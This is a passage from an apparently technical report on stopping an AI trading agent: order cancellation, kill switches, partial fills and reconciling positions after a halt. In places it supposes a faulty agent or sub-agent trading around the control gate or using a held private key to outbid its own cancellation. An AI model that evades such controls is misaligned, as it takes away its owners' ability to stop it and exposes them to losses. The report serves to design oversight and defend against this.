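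The deadline for escalation depends on how much the account could lose in the meantime and whether anyone will answer the telephone, so the owner should find out beforehand which number to call and what proof of identity the broker wants. A verbal agreement to cancel still needs to be confirmed. In the FIX example of a cancellation by telephone, the broker follows the call with an ExecutionReport that shows the final quantity and gives "verbal change" as the reason. The caller should insist on that report, or on the same figures in writing if the electronic connection is down.

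The market has now confirmed the outcome of all three orders in the example. The agent bought 550 shares of X through order A and none through order C, and sold 500 shares of Y through order B. Its own records showed 400 shares of X bought and no shares of Y sold.

### Mass cancellation

Sending a separate request for each order can be slow. If a faulty agent has 5,000 working orders and the broker accepts 100 messages a second, the requests take 50 seconds to send. FIX therefore has an OrderMassCancelRequest, a single message for requesting the cancellation of every order that matches certain criteria.

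The broker acknowledges this request with an OrderMassCancelReport, but that report doesn't confirm that any particular order was cancelled. According to the FIX Trading Community, each affected order gets its own ExecutionReport or OrderCancelReject. The halt program still has to collect the 5,000 results and follow up on any that are missing.

A mass cancellation can also miss an order that hasn't arrived yet. If the halt program had used one for the whole account, the broker would have cancelled A and B, and C would have reached the market just afterwards. The program wouldn't have received an "unknown order" reply to alert it, because the request didn't name C. A sensible approach is to send the mass cancellation first, since it removes most of the risk quickly, and then work through the gate's log order by order.

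Retries also need some care, because a rejected retry may only mean that the first request is still in progress. Cboe's *Order Cancel Request*, which covers the exchange's futures market, lets the sender label a mass cancellation and rejects another with the same label while the first is outstanding.

If the owner wants to keep a stop-loss order, the halt program needs narrower cancellation criteria or separate cancellation requests. A stop-loss order waiting outside the market for its trigger price can have the status New, like an ordinary working order. The FIX field WorkingIndicator can distinguish the two.

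### Cancelling when the connection drops

Cancel-on-disconnect needs no request, so it is useful when the halt program can't reach the market. FIA notes that a major network failure at the customer's end can also disable the other cancellation tools, leaving cancel-on-disconnect as the only automatic way to remove the orders.

It can miss orders for several reasons:

- It applies to one connection at a time. If the agent and its sub-agent use different connections and one drops, the other's orders stay in the market.
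- It may be off. On the cryptocurrency platform Bequant, it is off unless the customer asks for it when logging in, according to Bequant's *FIX 5.0 Trading Gateway*. Customers can also turn it on for individual orders.
- It may not exist for the kind of connection the agent uses. Kraken's *Order lifecycle* lists it as a feature of the cryptocurrency exchange's FIX connections, and Kraken also offers connections of other types.
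- The agent may trade through a broker whose own connection to the market stays up, as described earlier.

Cancellation can also start late. Bequant's system may take several seconds to detect a lost connection because it relies on missed heartbeats. At Knight's rate of 1,480 executions a second, a five-second delay would allow about 7,400 more executions.

Deliberately cutting the agent's connection can trigger the cancellation, but it also cuts off the reports of what the orders did. According to Saxo Bank's *FIX Trading API*, the bank stores execution reports generated while a customer is disconnected, so the reports aren't lost, but the customer can't see the fills as they happen. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) describes a similar problem when a broker's platform loses its connection to the exchange: customers may lose control of their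 orders and have no accurate information about them.

The halt program should therefore have its own connection, with permission to see and cancel the agent's orders. Then someone can cut the agent's connection, let the market cancel what it can, and check the results through the halt program's connection. FIA recommends that exchanges provide an independent tool of this kind. The 2012 version, which concerns brokers, describes a tool that would show almost exactly what a halt program needs: each order's current status, fills, history of changes and time stamps.

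### Kill switches run by the broker or market

If the owner's tools fail, the broker or market can cancel the orders. A broker can do this for a single customer, and FIA recommends that a trader not be able to override a kill switch the broker has activated. This gives the owner a stop that the agent can't release.

A market's kill switch may involve manual steps. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) covers BrokerTec, a European market for government bonds and repos (short-term loans secured on bonds). Its staff can cancel one order, all of a customer's orders, or every customer's orders in a particular instrument. To request a cancellation, a customer phones customer support and emails the details of each order, including its identifier, direction, amount and price. Staff check that the caller has authority and that the order hasn't traded, and a supervisor checks the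 action. Staff then cancel the order and email a confirmation.

Without these checks, anyone who knew the telephone number could cancel a competitor's orders. But the checks take time, and a customer whose computer has just failed may not be able to list the orders. The gate's log should therefore be available somewhere other than that computer, and a program can use it to prepare the email in advance.

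Others besides the customer can start this process. BrokerTec can cancel orders on its own initiative if they look like duplicates or mistakes. A regulator can order a suspension, and a clearing house, which guarantees that trades settle, can ask for cancellation if a member defaults. An owner may therefore find that someone else has cancelled half of a hedge. A halt program should treat an unexpected cancellation as a possible reason to halt and check what is left.

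Market kill switches can also make cancellations harder to confirm. CME's futures exchange rejects a firm's own cancellations and status requests while the exchange's kill switch is active. It is usually better to try ordinary and mass cancellation first, so that the results come back through the normal connection, and to use the market's switch if those fail. An exception is an agent that is still sending new orders past a broken gate, because blocking it matters more than getting an accurate count of its orders.

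### What the European rules require

Two EU technical standards cover these powers. RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms, and RTS 7 applies to the venues where they trade.

The firm's duty to cancel, described earlier, comes from Article 12 of RTS 6, which ESMA drafted and the European Commission adopted. The duty also covers clients' orders, so a broker subject to the rule must be able to cancel orders that a customer's agent has sent through it. The firm must also be able to trace each order to its source, because otherwise it couldn't stop one agent without stopping the rest.

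The article is only three short paragraphs long and leaves out most of the procedure above. It doesn't require the firm to block new orders first, query orders that get no reply, or establish how much of each order traded before the cancellation. It also doesn't give customers the right to have the firm press the button on request. A firm that sent a mass cancellation and never read the replies would struggle to argue that it had cancelled its orders, but the article doesn't define what counts as proof.

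Article 18 of RTS 7 covers the venue's side. In the British version, FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, a venue must be able to suspend a member's or trader's access, and to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three circumstances:

- The member asks for this because it is technically unable to delete the orders itself.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicate orders.
- The market operator or the regulator has suspended access.

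The same powers cover "sponsored access" clients, who use a member's trading code to send orders directly to the venue. An ordinary customer of a broker is in neither group and has to go through the broker. The venue must also be able to cancel completed trades, but only when its own systems have malfunctioned, so this duty doesn't help an owner whose agent bought the wrong thing.

Each venue must publish a cancellation policy that covers timing, procedures, reporting and disputes. Article 18 doesn't set a maximum time for cancellation or require the venue to send the final quantities in any particular form, so an agent's owner has to look up each venue's policy or ask the broker to do so.

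These rules have changed little recently. In April 2025 ESMA proposed replacing RTS 7 with a new version, mainly to revise the rules on circuit breakers and remove overlaps with a newer law on digital resilience. The draft moves the venue's kill powers to Article 16 and keeps them almost word for word. It also requires venues to check that a member's system handles cancel-on-disconnect correctly before the member first uses the system or makes a major update.

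On 26 February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for the national regulators that supervise algorithmic trading. It mainly covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, though it touches on AI. The briefing isn't binding, according to the law firm CMS (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists the Article 12 kill switch among the main requirements of the UK's version of RTS 6. A firm that runs AI agents thus has much the same legal duty to cancel orders as one that runs older trading algorithms.

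### Cancelling a blockchain transaction

An agent that trades on a public blockchain may have no broker to cancel its orders. On Ethereum, for example, a new transaction waits in a public pool until a validator, one of the computers that build the chain, includes it in a block. No one is responsible for deleting waiting transactions on request, so the sender can only submit a competing transaction that validators are more likely to include.

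Each account numbers its transactions in sequence, and the chain accepts only one transaction with each number from that account. To cancel number 7, the owner sends another transaction with the number 7 that does nothing, such as a transfer of zero to the same account, and offers a higher fee. Validators normally prefer the one that pays more. Whichever gets into a block first permanently excludes the other, so the cancellation fails if the original gets in first. The owner pays a fee in either case.

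This race resembles the one between a cancellation and a fill, but the evidence is better because anyone can read the chain, so the halt program doesn't depend on a reply from a particular broker. Once a transaction numbered 7 is in a block that the network treats as final, the outcome is settled. Before that, a transaction's absence from the chain doesn't prove that it was cancelled, just as a broker's failure to reply doesn't prove that an order was cancelled.

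Replacing one waiting transaction can also let later ones go through. Suppose the agent has sent transactions 7, 8 and 9, and number 7 is stuck because its fee is too low. The chain can't process 8 or 9 until 7 has gone through. If the halt program replaces only number 7, the chain can then process the other two, so the program should replace 8 and 9 first.

The halt program also needs the account's private key, the secret that authorises every transaction. No issuer can revoke an ordinary private key. If the agent holds a copy, it can outbid the cancellation or send new transactions, and the owner's main remedy is to move the assets to another account before the agent can. The gate should therefore hold the only copy the system uses, and sign transactions for the agent until the halt and for the halt program afterwards.

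## Partial fills and the position they leave

A confirmed cancellation ends an order but does not undo what the order has already bought or sold. In the worked example, the account now holds 550 shares of X and owes 500 of Y. The agent started with no position and was building a balanced pair. The position it has left is unbalanced, so somebody has to decide what to do with it.

### Four numbers for each order

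A broker's reports give four numbers for each order: the quantity ordered, the quantity filled, the quantity remaining and the average price.

| Order | Ordered | Filled | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (buy X) | 1,000 | 550 | 0 |
| B (sell Y) | 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
| C (buy X) | 500 | 0 | 0 |

For a working order, the quantity ordered equals the quantity filled plus the quantity remaining. OnixS's *FIX 5.0 SP1 : ExecutionReport &lt;8&gt; message* gives this as the general rule but lists cancelled orders among the exceptions, because their remaining quantity can drop to zero without any more fills. A program should therefore read the filled quantity directly. If it calculates fills as ordered minus remaining, it will work correctly until the halt and then count all 1,000 shares of order A as bought.

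Changed orders can also be miscounted. If the agent replaces an order after 300 shares have filled, and the new version then fills 200 more, the broker reports 500 filled on the new version. Adding the totals for both versions counts the first 300 shares twice.

The average price weights each fill by its size, according to Cboe's *Execution Report Message Fields*. If order A bought 400 shares at $49.90 and 150 at $50, the average is $27,460 / 550, or about $49.93. For simplicity, the calculations below use the order prices, $50 for X and $20 for Y.

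### Bounding the exposure before confirmations arrive

The halt program can calculate the largest and smallest positions it could be left with before the market confirms anything. It finds the largest by assuming that every open buy order fills completely and no open sell order fills at all, and the smallest by assuming the reverse.

The agent's records show 400 X at the halt. Order A could add 600 and order C another 500, so the account holds between 400 and 1,500. Order B could have sold between 0 and 2,500 Y. Net exposure, the value of X held minus the value of Y owed, is therefore between −$30,000 (400 × $50 − 2,500 × $20) and $75,000 (1,500 × $50), and each confirmation narrows that range.

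| What the halt program knows | X | Y | Net exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing confirmed | 400 to 1,500 | −2,500 to 0 | −$30,000 to $75,000 |
| A bought 550 | 550 to 1,050 | −2,500 to 0 | −$22,500 to $52,500 |
| C bought none | 550 | −2,500 to 0 | −$22,500 to $27,500 |
| B sold 500 | 550 | −500 | $17,500 |

Order B accounts for $50,000 of the original $105,000 range, more than either of the others. If staff can phone about only one order, it should be B, even though the agent's records show no activity on it.

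Someone who can't wait might hedge on an estimate. Selling $22,500 of X would shift the range to between −$52,500 and $52,500, which cuts the worst case by 30%. No other trade can do better, because a trade shifts the range without narrowing it. If the two sides of the pair turn out to have filled evenly, the hedge will unbalance the account.

The top of the range is also more likely than it looks, because the frozen account in the earlier example reached it when the market fell.

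These bounds depend on a complete list of orders, so the real exposure can lie outside them if the sub-agent has an order that nobody has found. Net exposure can also understate risk. If every order filled, the account would be only $25,000 net long, but it would have $125,000 exposed to how the two prices move relative to each other.

### Why half a hedge can be riskier than the whole trade

Suppose X and Y typically move 2% a day together, and each also moves 0.5% on its own. If these movements are independent, the typical daily gain or loss is the square root of (2% of net exposure)² + (0.5% of X)² + (0.5% of Y)².

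| Position | Value of X | Value of Y | Net exposure | Typical daily gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Whole pair | $50,000 | −$50,000 | $0 | $354 |
| Left after the halt | $27,500 | −$10,000 | $17,500 | $379 |
| Only order A filled | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $1,031 |

The position left after the halt is slightly riskier than the whole pair, even though it has less than half as much money in the market. It also carries a different kind of risk. The agent meant to bet on X doing better than Y, but the owner now has a bet on the whole market.

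Whether the halt reduces risk depends on how closely the shares are linked. If each day they move 1% together and 1% separately, the partial position typically gains or loses $341 a day, compared with $707 for the whole pair, so the halt has reduced the risk.

Options can make the difference much larger. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a trade that sells a put with a $100 strike price and buys one with a $95 strike price as protection, collecting $1 a share. On a standard contract for 100 shares, the trade can lose at most $400, but without the protective put it can lose $9,900. A halt between the two orders could leave the agent with the unprotected position. The agent should therefore buy the protective put first, so that a halt before the sale costs only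 the price of an unneeded option.

When trading a pair of shares, the agent can alternate small orders. If it buys 100 X, sells 250 Y and waits for both to fill before continuing, a halt will leave it at most $5,000 out of balance. The drawback is that the price may move against it while it waits.

In May 2018, Citigroup's London trading arm accidentally bought shares without making the matching sale, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction with no price limit. They didn't notice the rejected sale until the auction was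 over. The purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The monitoring screen didn't link the two orders, and staff worked through its alerts one by one instead of starting with the largest. An agent's orders should carry a label identifying the other half of the trade, because the person or program cleaning up may have no other way to match the two.

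### When the count changes again

A confirmed count can still change, because a fill report can arrive late and the market can correct or withdraw a fill it has already reported. If the market withdrew the sale of 500 Y, net exposure in the example would rise from $17,500 to $27,500. The halt program should keep every fill and correction, and recalculate the position whenever a new one arrives.

Exchanges can also cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, within a time limit. FIA prefers that they adjust the price instead, because an adjustment changes the trade's value but not how many shares each side holds. Cancelling a trade can cause problems for anyone who has already relied on the share count. If the owner sells all 550 X and the exchange then cancels a purchase of 150, the account owes 150 shares. When a faulty agent has traded at strange prices, it is worth checking, before selling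 anything, whether the exchange is reviewing those trades.

### The Citigroup basket of 2 May 2022

The same Citigroup business produced a much larger set of partial fills four years later. On a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of $444 billion.

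The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the basket passed through Citigroup's systems. The trader checked the size in a screen field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price, and the trader mistook the resulting −58,000,000 for the intended value. A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those that could be overridden.

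| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that a trader can't override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

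The algorithm cut each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. This probably limited the damage more than anything else, because less than 1% of the $189 billion traded in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of what it had sold.

The staff covering the monitoring desk that morning didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team emailed them about the problem 20 minutes after it was over. The trader caught the mistake at 09:07, on a screen showing the desk's total exposure. He or she expected to be about $1.1 billion long but saw a short position of $800 million, which was growing. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket and succeeded at 09:10:30. Comparing expected and actual exposure can thus catch an error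 that hundreds of separate warnings have failed to stop, and a program could do it every few seconds.

### Suspended orders and cancelled orders

The $163 billion of suspended orders had stopped trading, but authorized staff could release them to the market again. FIX Trading Community lists "Suspended" and "Canceled" as separate order statuses, and its examples include orders that a market reinstates after a trading halt and orders that it cancels.

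The halt program should therefore count the unfilled part of a suspended order as if it could still trade. If the broker had suspended order A after 550 fills instead of cancelling it, the account could still end up with 1,000 X, and the upper bound would be $22,500 higher. A safe halt should rely on suspension only until the cancellation comes through, because somebody who doesn't know the history could release the order.

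The two regulators describe the end of the Citigroup case differently. The FCA says the trader cancelled the entire order at 09:10:30, while the PRA says the trader cancelled the unsuspended orders. If the PRA's wording is exact, up to $163 billion of mistaken orders were still in the system at that point, where someone still had to release or delete them.

### Choices for what is left

Once the count is firm, the owner can do one of five things with the remaining position.

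| Choice | In the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Trade nothing | The loss can keep growing |
| Hedge | Sell short another 875 Y | The account takes on a larger total position |
| Hand to a person | Trade nothing until they decide | They may arrive too late |
| Flatten slowly | Sell X and buy back Y in small pieces | Exposure lasts until the end |
| Flatten at once | Sell 550 X and buy back 500 Y now | The account pays whatever the market asks |

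In practice these options overlap, since the position is held while a person is on the way and a partial sale can serve as a hedge. Selling 350 X, worth $17,500, would leave $10,000 on each side and, under the same assumptions as before, cut the typical daily gain or loss from $379 to $71. Shorting another 875 Y, also worth $17,500, would balance the account too, but would only cut the typical gain or loss to $194. When both trades are possible, reducing the larger side is better than adding to the smaller one.

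Flattening means trading $37,500 of shares. At a trading cost of 0.1%, the owner would spend less than $40, which is worth paying. In a panic the cost might be 3%, or $1,125, which is roughly what the position would typically gain or lose over nine trading days. Halts and panics often happen together, so the owner can't assume that trading will cost as little as it does in a calm market.

### What happens when many agents sell

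The cost of flattening a position also depends on who else is selling. Wang and Saxena studied this in a simulated market, which they built as part of FARSIGHT, a framework for assessing trading agents. In the simulation, a single stock with a true value of $100 trades for an hour. Some traders buy whenever the price is below $100 and sell whenever it is above. Each AI agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, based on how one of three real models answered when asked what to do in similar conditions.

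The researchers then added large outside sales to the market. The table shows the average of the deepest price falls with 400 agents behaving like DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that sold most readily when prices fell.

| Setting | Smaller sell-off | Larger crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With limits that stop trading | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With an order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |

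The limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. They kept the agents from deepening the larger crash and removed most of the agents' effect on the smaller one. The order freeze blocked all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price and, like the limits, took effect without waiting for a model to respond.

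Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% loss. It caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, whose sales triggered still more. The order freeze didn't help because the stop-loss sales bypassed it.

A rough calculation shows how the price could fall so far. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the simulated price by $0.0004. If all 400 agents each sold their 300 shares in the same second, the price would drop by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48. The model makes this effect up to five times stronger when prices are volatile. The simulation is better evidence that the price would fall than of how far it would fall, because real American exchanges pause trading in large stocks when the price moves too far. A real collapse would probably be slower and might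 be smaller.

Keeping stop-loss orders through a halt, as advised earlier, protects a single account, but if hundreds of accounts have orders with the same trigger price, those orders can together cause the price fall they are meant to protect against.

Selling in pieces makes the crash shallower, but it is still deeper than without agents. When each of the 400 agents split its sale into two orders, the larger crash reached 13.2%. With four orders it reached 11.2%, compared with 9.2% without agents.

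The freeze also caused false halts. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek-based agents 0.6 times on average. Agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the price more by buying whenever it dipped, and the freeze stopped them 2.4 times. Over a 6.5-hour trading day, that is about 4 false halts for the DeepSeek agents and 16 for the Gemini agents. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal price variation reduced the hourly figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Some of these rates are tolerable for a freeze that ends by itself after ten minutes, but not for a latch that a person has to reset.

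The results held up when Wang and Saxena varied the simulation across 15 settings, including faster decisions, noisier prices and a mixture of models. In every setting, 400 agents deepened the larger crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the freeze and limits together kept every fall within 1.1 points of what it would have been without agents. But the simulation covers only one thinly traded share, and it would take more agents to have the same effect on a more heavily traded one. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, though nobody knows how many would sell the same share at once.

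The simulation also favours holding, since its price returns to the true value within the hour. Wang and Saxena partly address this with a test in which the true value permanently falls by 8%. Without controls, the agents' own sales pushed the price at least 9.6% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. This is good evidence against everyone selling together, but it doesn't show that an owner who sells before the others would do badly. The simulation has no margin calls, which are the main reason an owner may be unable to hold.

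### When flattening is the safer choice

Someone who owns shares outright can wait out a fall if they are willing to bear it, but someone who borrowed to buy them may not be able to. Suppose an account has $50,000 of shares, $40,000 of it borrowed, and the broker requires the owner's stake to stay above 10% of the shares' value. Once the shares fall to about $44,400, a drop of 11%, the broker can demand more money or sell. With $20 of shares for every $1 of the owner's money and a 2% requirement, a 3% drop is enough. Holding the position then means letting the broker choose when to sell, probably at a bad time.

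This happened across the cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025. President Trump threatened new tariffs on China at 4:50 p.m. Traditional markets were closed and crypto took the full shock, as White points out in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) put the liquidated positions at a record $19 billion and listed borrowing, automatic sales and thin trading at that hour among the causes. Exchanges can close positions before their owners can react, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*, and some traders couldn't manage their risk because the exchanges' screens had frozen.

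Auto-deleveraging also hurt hedged accounts. Under this procedure, an exchange that can't cover its losing customers' debts closes other customers' profitable positions. According to a report by the exchange BitMEX, as described by The Defiant, this closed parts of balanced trades and left firms exposed as prices kept falling. An account left with half a hedge has a good reason to flatten early, while it can still choose what to sell.

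A market that never closes also has no overnight break in which somebody could look at a halted account. A stock can open at a very different price in the morning, but its owner knows when trading will resume. A crypto position in an account halted late on a Friday could go through a whole crash before anyone is back at work.

Options expire, so an account's position can change even if a halted agent does nothing. In July 2026, contracts expiring on the day they traded made up 66.2% of trading in S&P 500 index options, according to Wang and Saxena, and Robinhood began letting customers' agents trade options the same month. If an agent has sold a put on a share at a strike price of $100 and the share closes at $98 on the day the put expires, the buyer can exercise the option, and the account then has to buy 100 shares for $10,000.

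An order to flatten can also fail. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that a stop-loss order may have no buyers when prices are in free fall. NexusFi, a site for traders, describes a kill switch that tried to sell 14 futures contracts during an announcement by the US central bank. The exchange was rejecting that type of order at the time, and the trader's program waited for a confirmation and then shut down, leaving nothing to manage the contracts. The account is anecdotal but plausible. A program that flattens a position has to follow up its own orders as carefully as it did the agent's.

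### A rule for deciding

The owner can turn all this into a rule, but has to do so before the halt because the gate blocks new trades until a person authorises one. If the halt program is ever allowed to trade on its own, the owner has to approve that in advance and set a limit, such as never selling more than the confirmed holding.

1. **Who is watching?** Estimate how long it will take for somebody with authority to trade to reach the account. At night or on a holiday, use the realistic time and not the one in the staff handbook.
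2. **How fast can the loss grow?** Take three times the typical daily gain or loss and multiply it by the square root of that waiting time in days. If the result is within the tolerable loss, and no margin call or expiry is likely first, hold the position and hand it over.
3. **What is the smallest trade that fixes it?** If the loss could grow too large, reduce the bigger side until it no longer can. Flatten completely only if that isn't enough, and do it slowly unless a deadline is close.
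4. **How many agents would do the same?** Add up what every account under the same rule would sell. If that is a noticeable share of normal trading, the accounts should halt and hold, and one program or person should sell for all of them in turn.

Suppose the owner in the example can tolerate a further loss of $1,000. The position typically gains or loses $379 a day, so the second step allows it to wait for about three-quarters of a trading day, or five hours. That is long enough if the halt comes at 10 a.m. and a colleague is back from a meeting at noon. If nobody will look until the next afternoon, the halt program can sell 350 X. By the same calculation, the account could then wait for about 22 trading days. This modest sale removes the urgency, but nobody should leave the account for a month, because the square-root rule understates sudden jumps.

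If 1,000 copies of the agent held the same position, their sales would total $17.5 million. Unless the trading volume in X is far larger than that, the copies should hold their positions and the firm should bring in a person.

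## Reconciling positions and the agent's own state

A rule for holding or selling depends on an accurate share count. In the worked example, the agent's ledger shows 400 shares of X and none of Y, while the broker's account shows 550 X held and 500 Y owed. The halt cut the ledger off from later reports, and if a fault in the ledger triggered the halt, even the earlier entries are doubtful. The agent's records therefore have to be checked against a source outside the agent.

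Article 17 of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), already requires a European investment firm to reconcile its trading logs with what its venues, brokers and clearing members report about its orders and exposure. The firm must do this in real time where they report in real time. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a short answer to a question about the article, explains "reconcile" as comparing the firm's own reports with external ones. A safe halt needs more than that, because the position remains in doubt until someone has explained any difference.

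### Which record answers which question

A drop copy is a second copy of a trader's execution reports, which the exchange sends in near real time. CME Group's *Drop Copy 4.0 Service for iLink* describes it as travelling on a separate, dedicated path, so a fault in the agent's own connection needn't affect it. CME Group also says it is read-only, so a halt program can't use it to cancel orders and a faulty agent can't use it to trade.

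Exchanges and brokers may also supply a feed of cleared trades. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) warns that this feed may lag and that it omits unfilled orders and cancellations, so it can confirm that a trade happened but not that an order is no longer live.

| Question | Record that prevails | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Can this order still trade? | The market's order status | Under a second |
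| How much did this order trade? | The market's execution reports, checked against the drop copy | About a second |
| What does the account hold or owe now? | The broker's position record | Seconds to minutes |
| What has actually changed hands? | The clearing or custody account | One business day for American shares |

The broker's position record takes precedence for the whole account because it includes changes that order reports don't show, such as share transfers, exercised options and trades made by telephone. The custody account is the final authority on ownership, but it is no use for a decision due within ten minutes.

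A drop copy covers one exchange, and its contents vary between exchanges. Customers of a retail broker probably can't get one. They can instead use the halt program's own login to read the broker's order history and position list and compare the two, although a mistake at the broker could affect both.

### Balances read at different moments

The account can change while the halt program is reading its records, so the program may combine readings from different moments into a state that never existed. When the program sent its cancel request, order A, for 1,000 shares, had 400 filled and 600 still working. Then another 100 traded. If the program reads the position before that trade and the list of working orders after it, it finds 400 shares held and 500 working, a total of 900. If it reads the orders before the trade and the position after it, it finds 600 working and 500 held, a total of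 1,100.

Chandy and Lamport's 1985 paper *Distributed Snapshots* compares recording the state of a running distributed system to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. One photograph can't cover the whole sky, and the birds keep moving while the photographers take several. The paper's simplest example is a token that two computers pass back and forth. If an observer records the sender just before the token leaves and the connection just afterwards, the combined record shows two tokens. If the observer records the connection just before the token leaves and the sender just afterwards, it shows none.

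The paper's solution uses a message called a marker. A computer records its state, then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before sending anything else. Any computer that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state records it immediately. Messages that arrive on a connection after the receiver has recorded its state, but before that connection's marker, count as in transit. The combined recorded state may not match the system at any single instant, but the system could have passed through it on the way from its state at the start to its state at the end. No token appears twice or disappears.

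The marker method works only if every computer cooperates and every connection delivers its messages in order without losing any. A broker is unlikely to send markers for one customer. The halt program can instead choose a cut-off time and use the market's time stamps to sort every trade into before or after it. It can also stop the agent's trading before taking readings. Once the gate is closed and the market has confirmed every cancellation, readings taken a minute apart should agree.

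### The reconciliation procedure

1. Fix a cut-off just after the last confirmed cancellation. A trade belongs before the cut-off if it happened before it, however late the report arrives.
2. Recover any missing messages.
3. Rebuild the position from individual fills. Start from the last position on which the agent's records and the broker's agreed, add the purchases and subtract the sales. Ignore the agent's running total.
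4. Compare the result with the broker's share counts, working orders and cash. If a sub-agent bought 100 X and sold them at a loss, the share count will match but the cash won't.
5. Classify each break, meaning each difference that nobody has explained yet.
6. Correct the records, get fresh figures from the broker and run the comparison again, because one error can hide another.

The second step relies on sequence numbers. According to OnixS's *Session Protocol*, FIX connections don't acknowledge individual messages, and the receiver detects a loss by a gap in the numbering. If message 215 follows message 212, two are missing, and the receiver requests them again. A lost final message leaves no gap until another message follows it. The halt program can expose the gap by sending a test request, which the other side answers with a numbered heartbeat.

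According to Kraken's *Resend Request*, the reply to a resend request can contain either the original messages, marked as possible duplicates, or a notice to skip ahead because they are no longer available. Either reply can make the count of fills wrong. A resent fill may already be in the records, so the program has to match fills by the market's execution number. Matching by size and price isn't safe, because two separate fills can have the same size and price.

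The program can't tell from the notice whether a skip covers only administrative messages, but it can compare its recorded fills with the total in the confirmed cancellation. For order A, the market reported a total of 550, made up of fills of 400, 100 and 50. If the program has recorded only 500, the fill of 50 is still missing.

When CME's drop copy service switches to a backup, the message sequence numbers jump by 4,000, and CME Group recommends requesting everything in between. It allows at most 2,500 messages per request, so covering the gap takes at least two requests. A number that is lower than expected is more serious. Cboe says the receiver should end the connection unless the message is marked as a duplicate or deliberately resets the count.

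### Classifying the breaks

| Kind of break | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One source hasn't caught up | Wait for that source's usual delay, then compare again |
| Missing fill | The market has an execution number that the ledger lacks | Add the fill |
| Duplicate | The ledger has the same execution number twice | Remove one |
| Wrong account | Equal and opposite breaks in two accounts | Ask the broker to move the trade |
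| Unknown origin | No order in the gate's log explains it | Keep the agent halted and investigate |

Labelling a break "timing" is tempting because it requires no work, so the label should expire. If the broker usually updates its positions within five minutes, a timing break that is still there after ten needs another explanation.

The origin of a break can be hard to trace, as Knight's staff found with the positions in their account. The cause may be harmless. For example, a two-for-one share split doubles the holding, which can look like a duplicate until somebody checks the company's announcements. But the break could also mean that a sub-agent or a thief has traded without going through the gate. In that case, the suspension hasn't worked and the halt program has to return to the suspension step.

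Nobody should trade to make a break disappear. If the ledger shows 400 shares of X and the broker shows 550, selling 150 makes the numbers match but leaves the owner with the wrong position and the wrong explanation for the break.

### The two breaks in the example

The last message the agent processed was number 212. The halt program recovers the later messages and applies them to the agent's position of 400 X and no Y. The message numbers are invented, and the table shows only messages that report a fill or end an order.

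| Message | Order | Report | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | B | Sold 500 Y | 400 | −500 |
| 214 | A | Bought 100 X | 500 | −500 |
| 216 | A | Bought 50 X | 550 | −500 |
| 217 | A | Cancelled, 550 filled in total | 550 | −500 |
| 219 | B | Cancelled, 500 filled in total | 550 | −500 |
| 222 | C | Cancelled, none filled | 550 | −500 |

The Y break comes from message 213. Order B had already sold 500 shares when the halt began, but the report was still on its way. The X break comes from messages 214 and 216, which report two fills that happened while the cancellation was pending. The ledger is missing all three fills, and adding them makes it agree with the broker's position record.

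Cash provides a further check. At the order prices, the account spent $27,500 on X and received $10,000 for Y, so its cash should have fallen by $17,500, ignoring fees. A fall of $22,500 means the agent's $5,000 payment has also left the account. A fall of $17,500 means the payment hasn't left yet, though it still might. The cash balance doesn't show whether the recipient has the money.

### When reconciliation is finished

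The halt program can declare the account reconciled when it meets four conditions together:

- No order is working, apart from any that the owner chose to keep.
- No action has an unknown outcome.
- No break lacks an explanation.
- Nothing has changed for longer than the slowest report takes to arrive.

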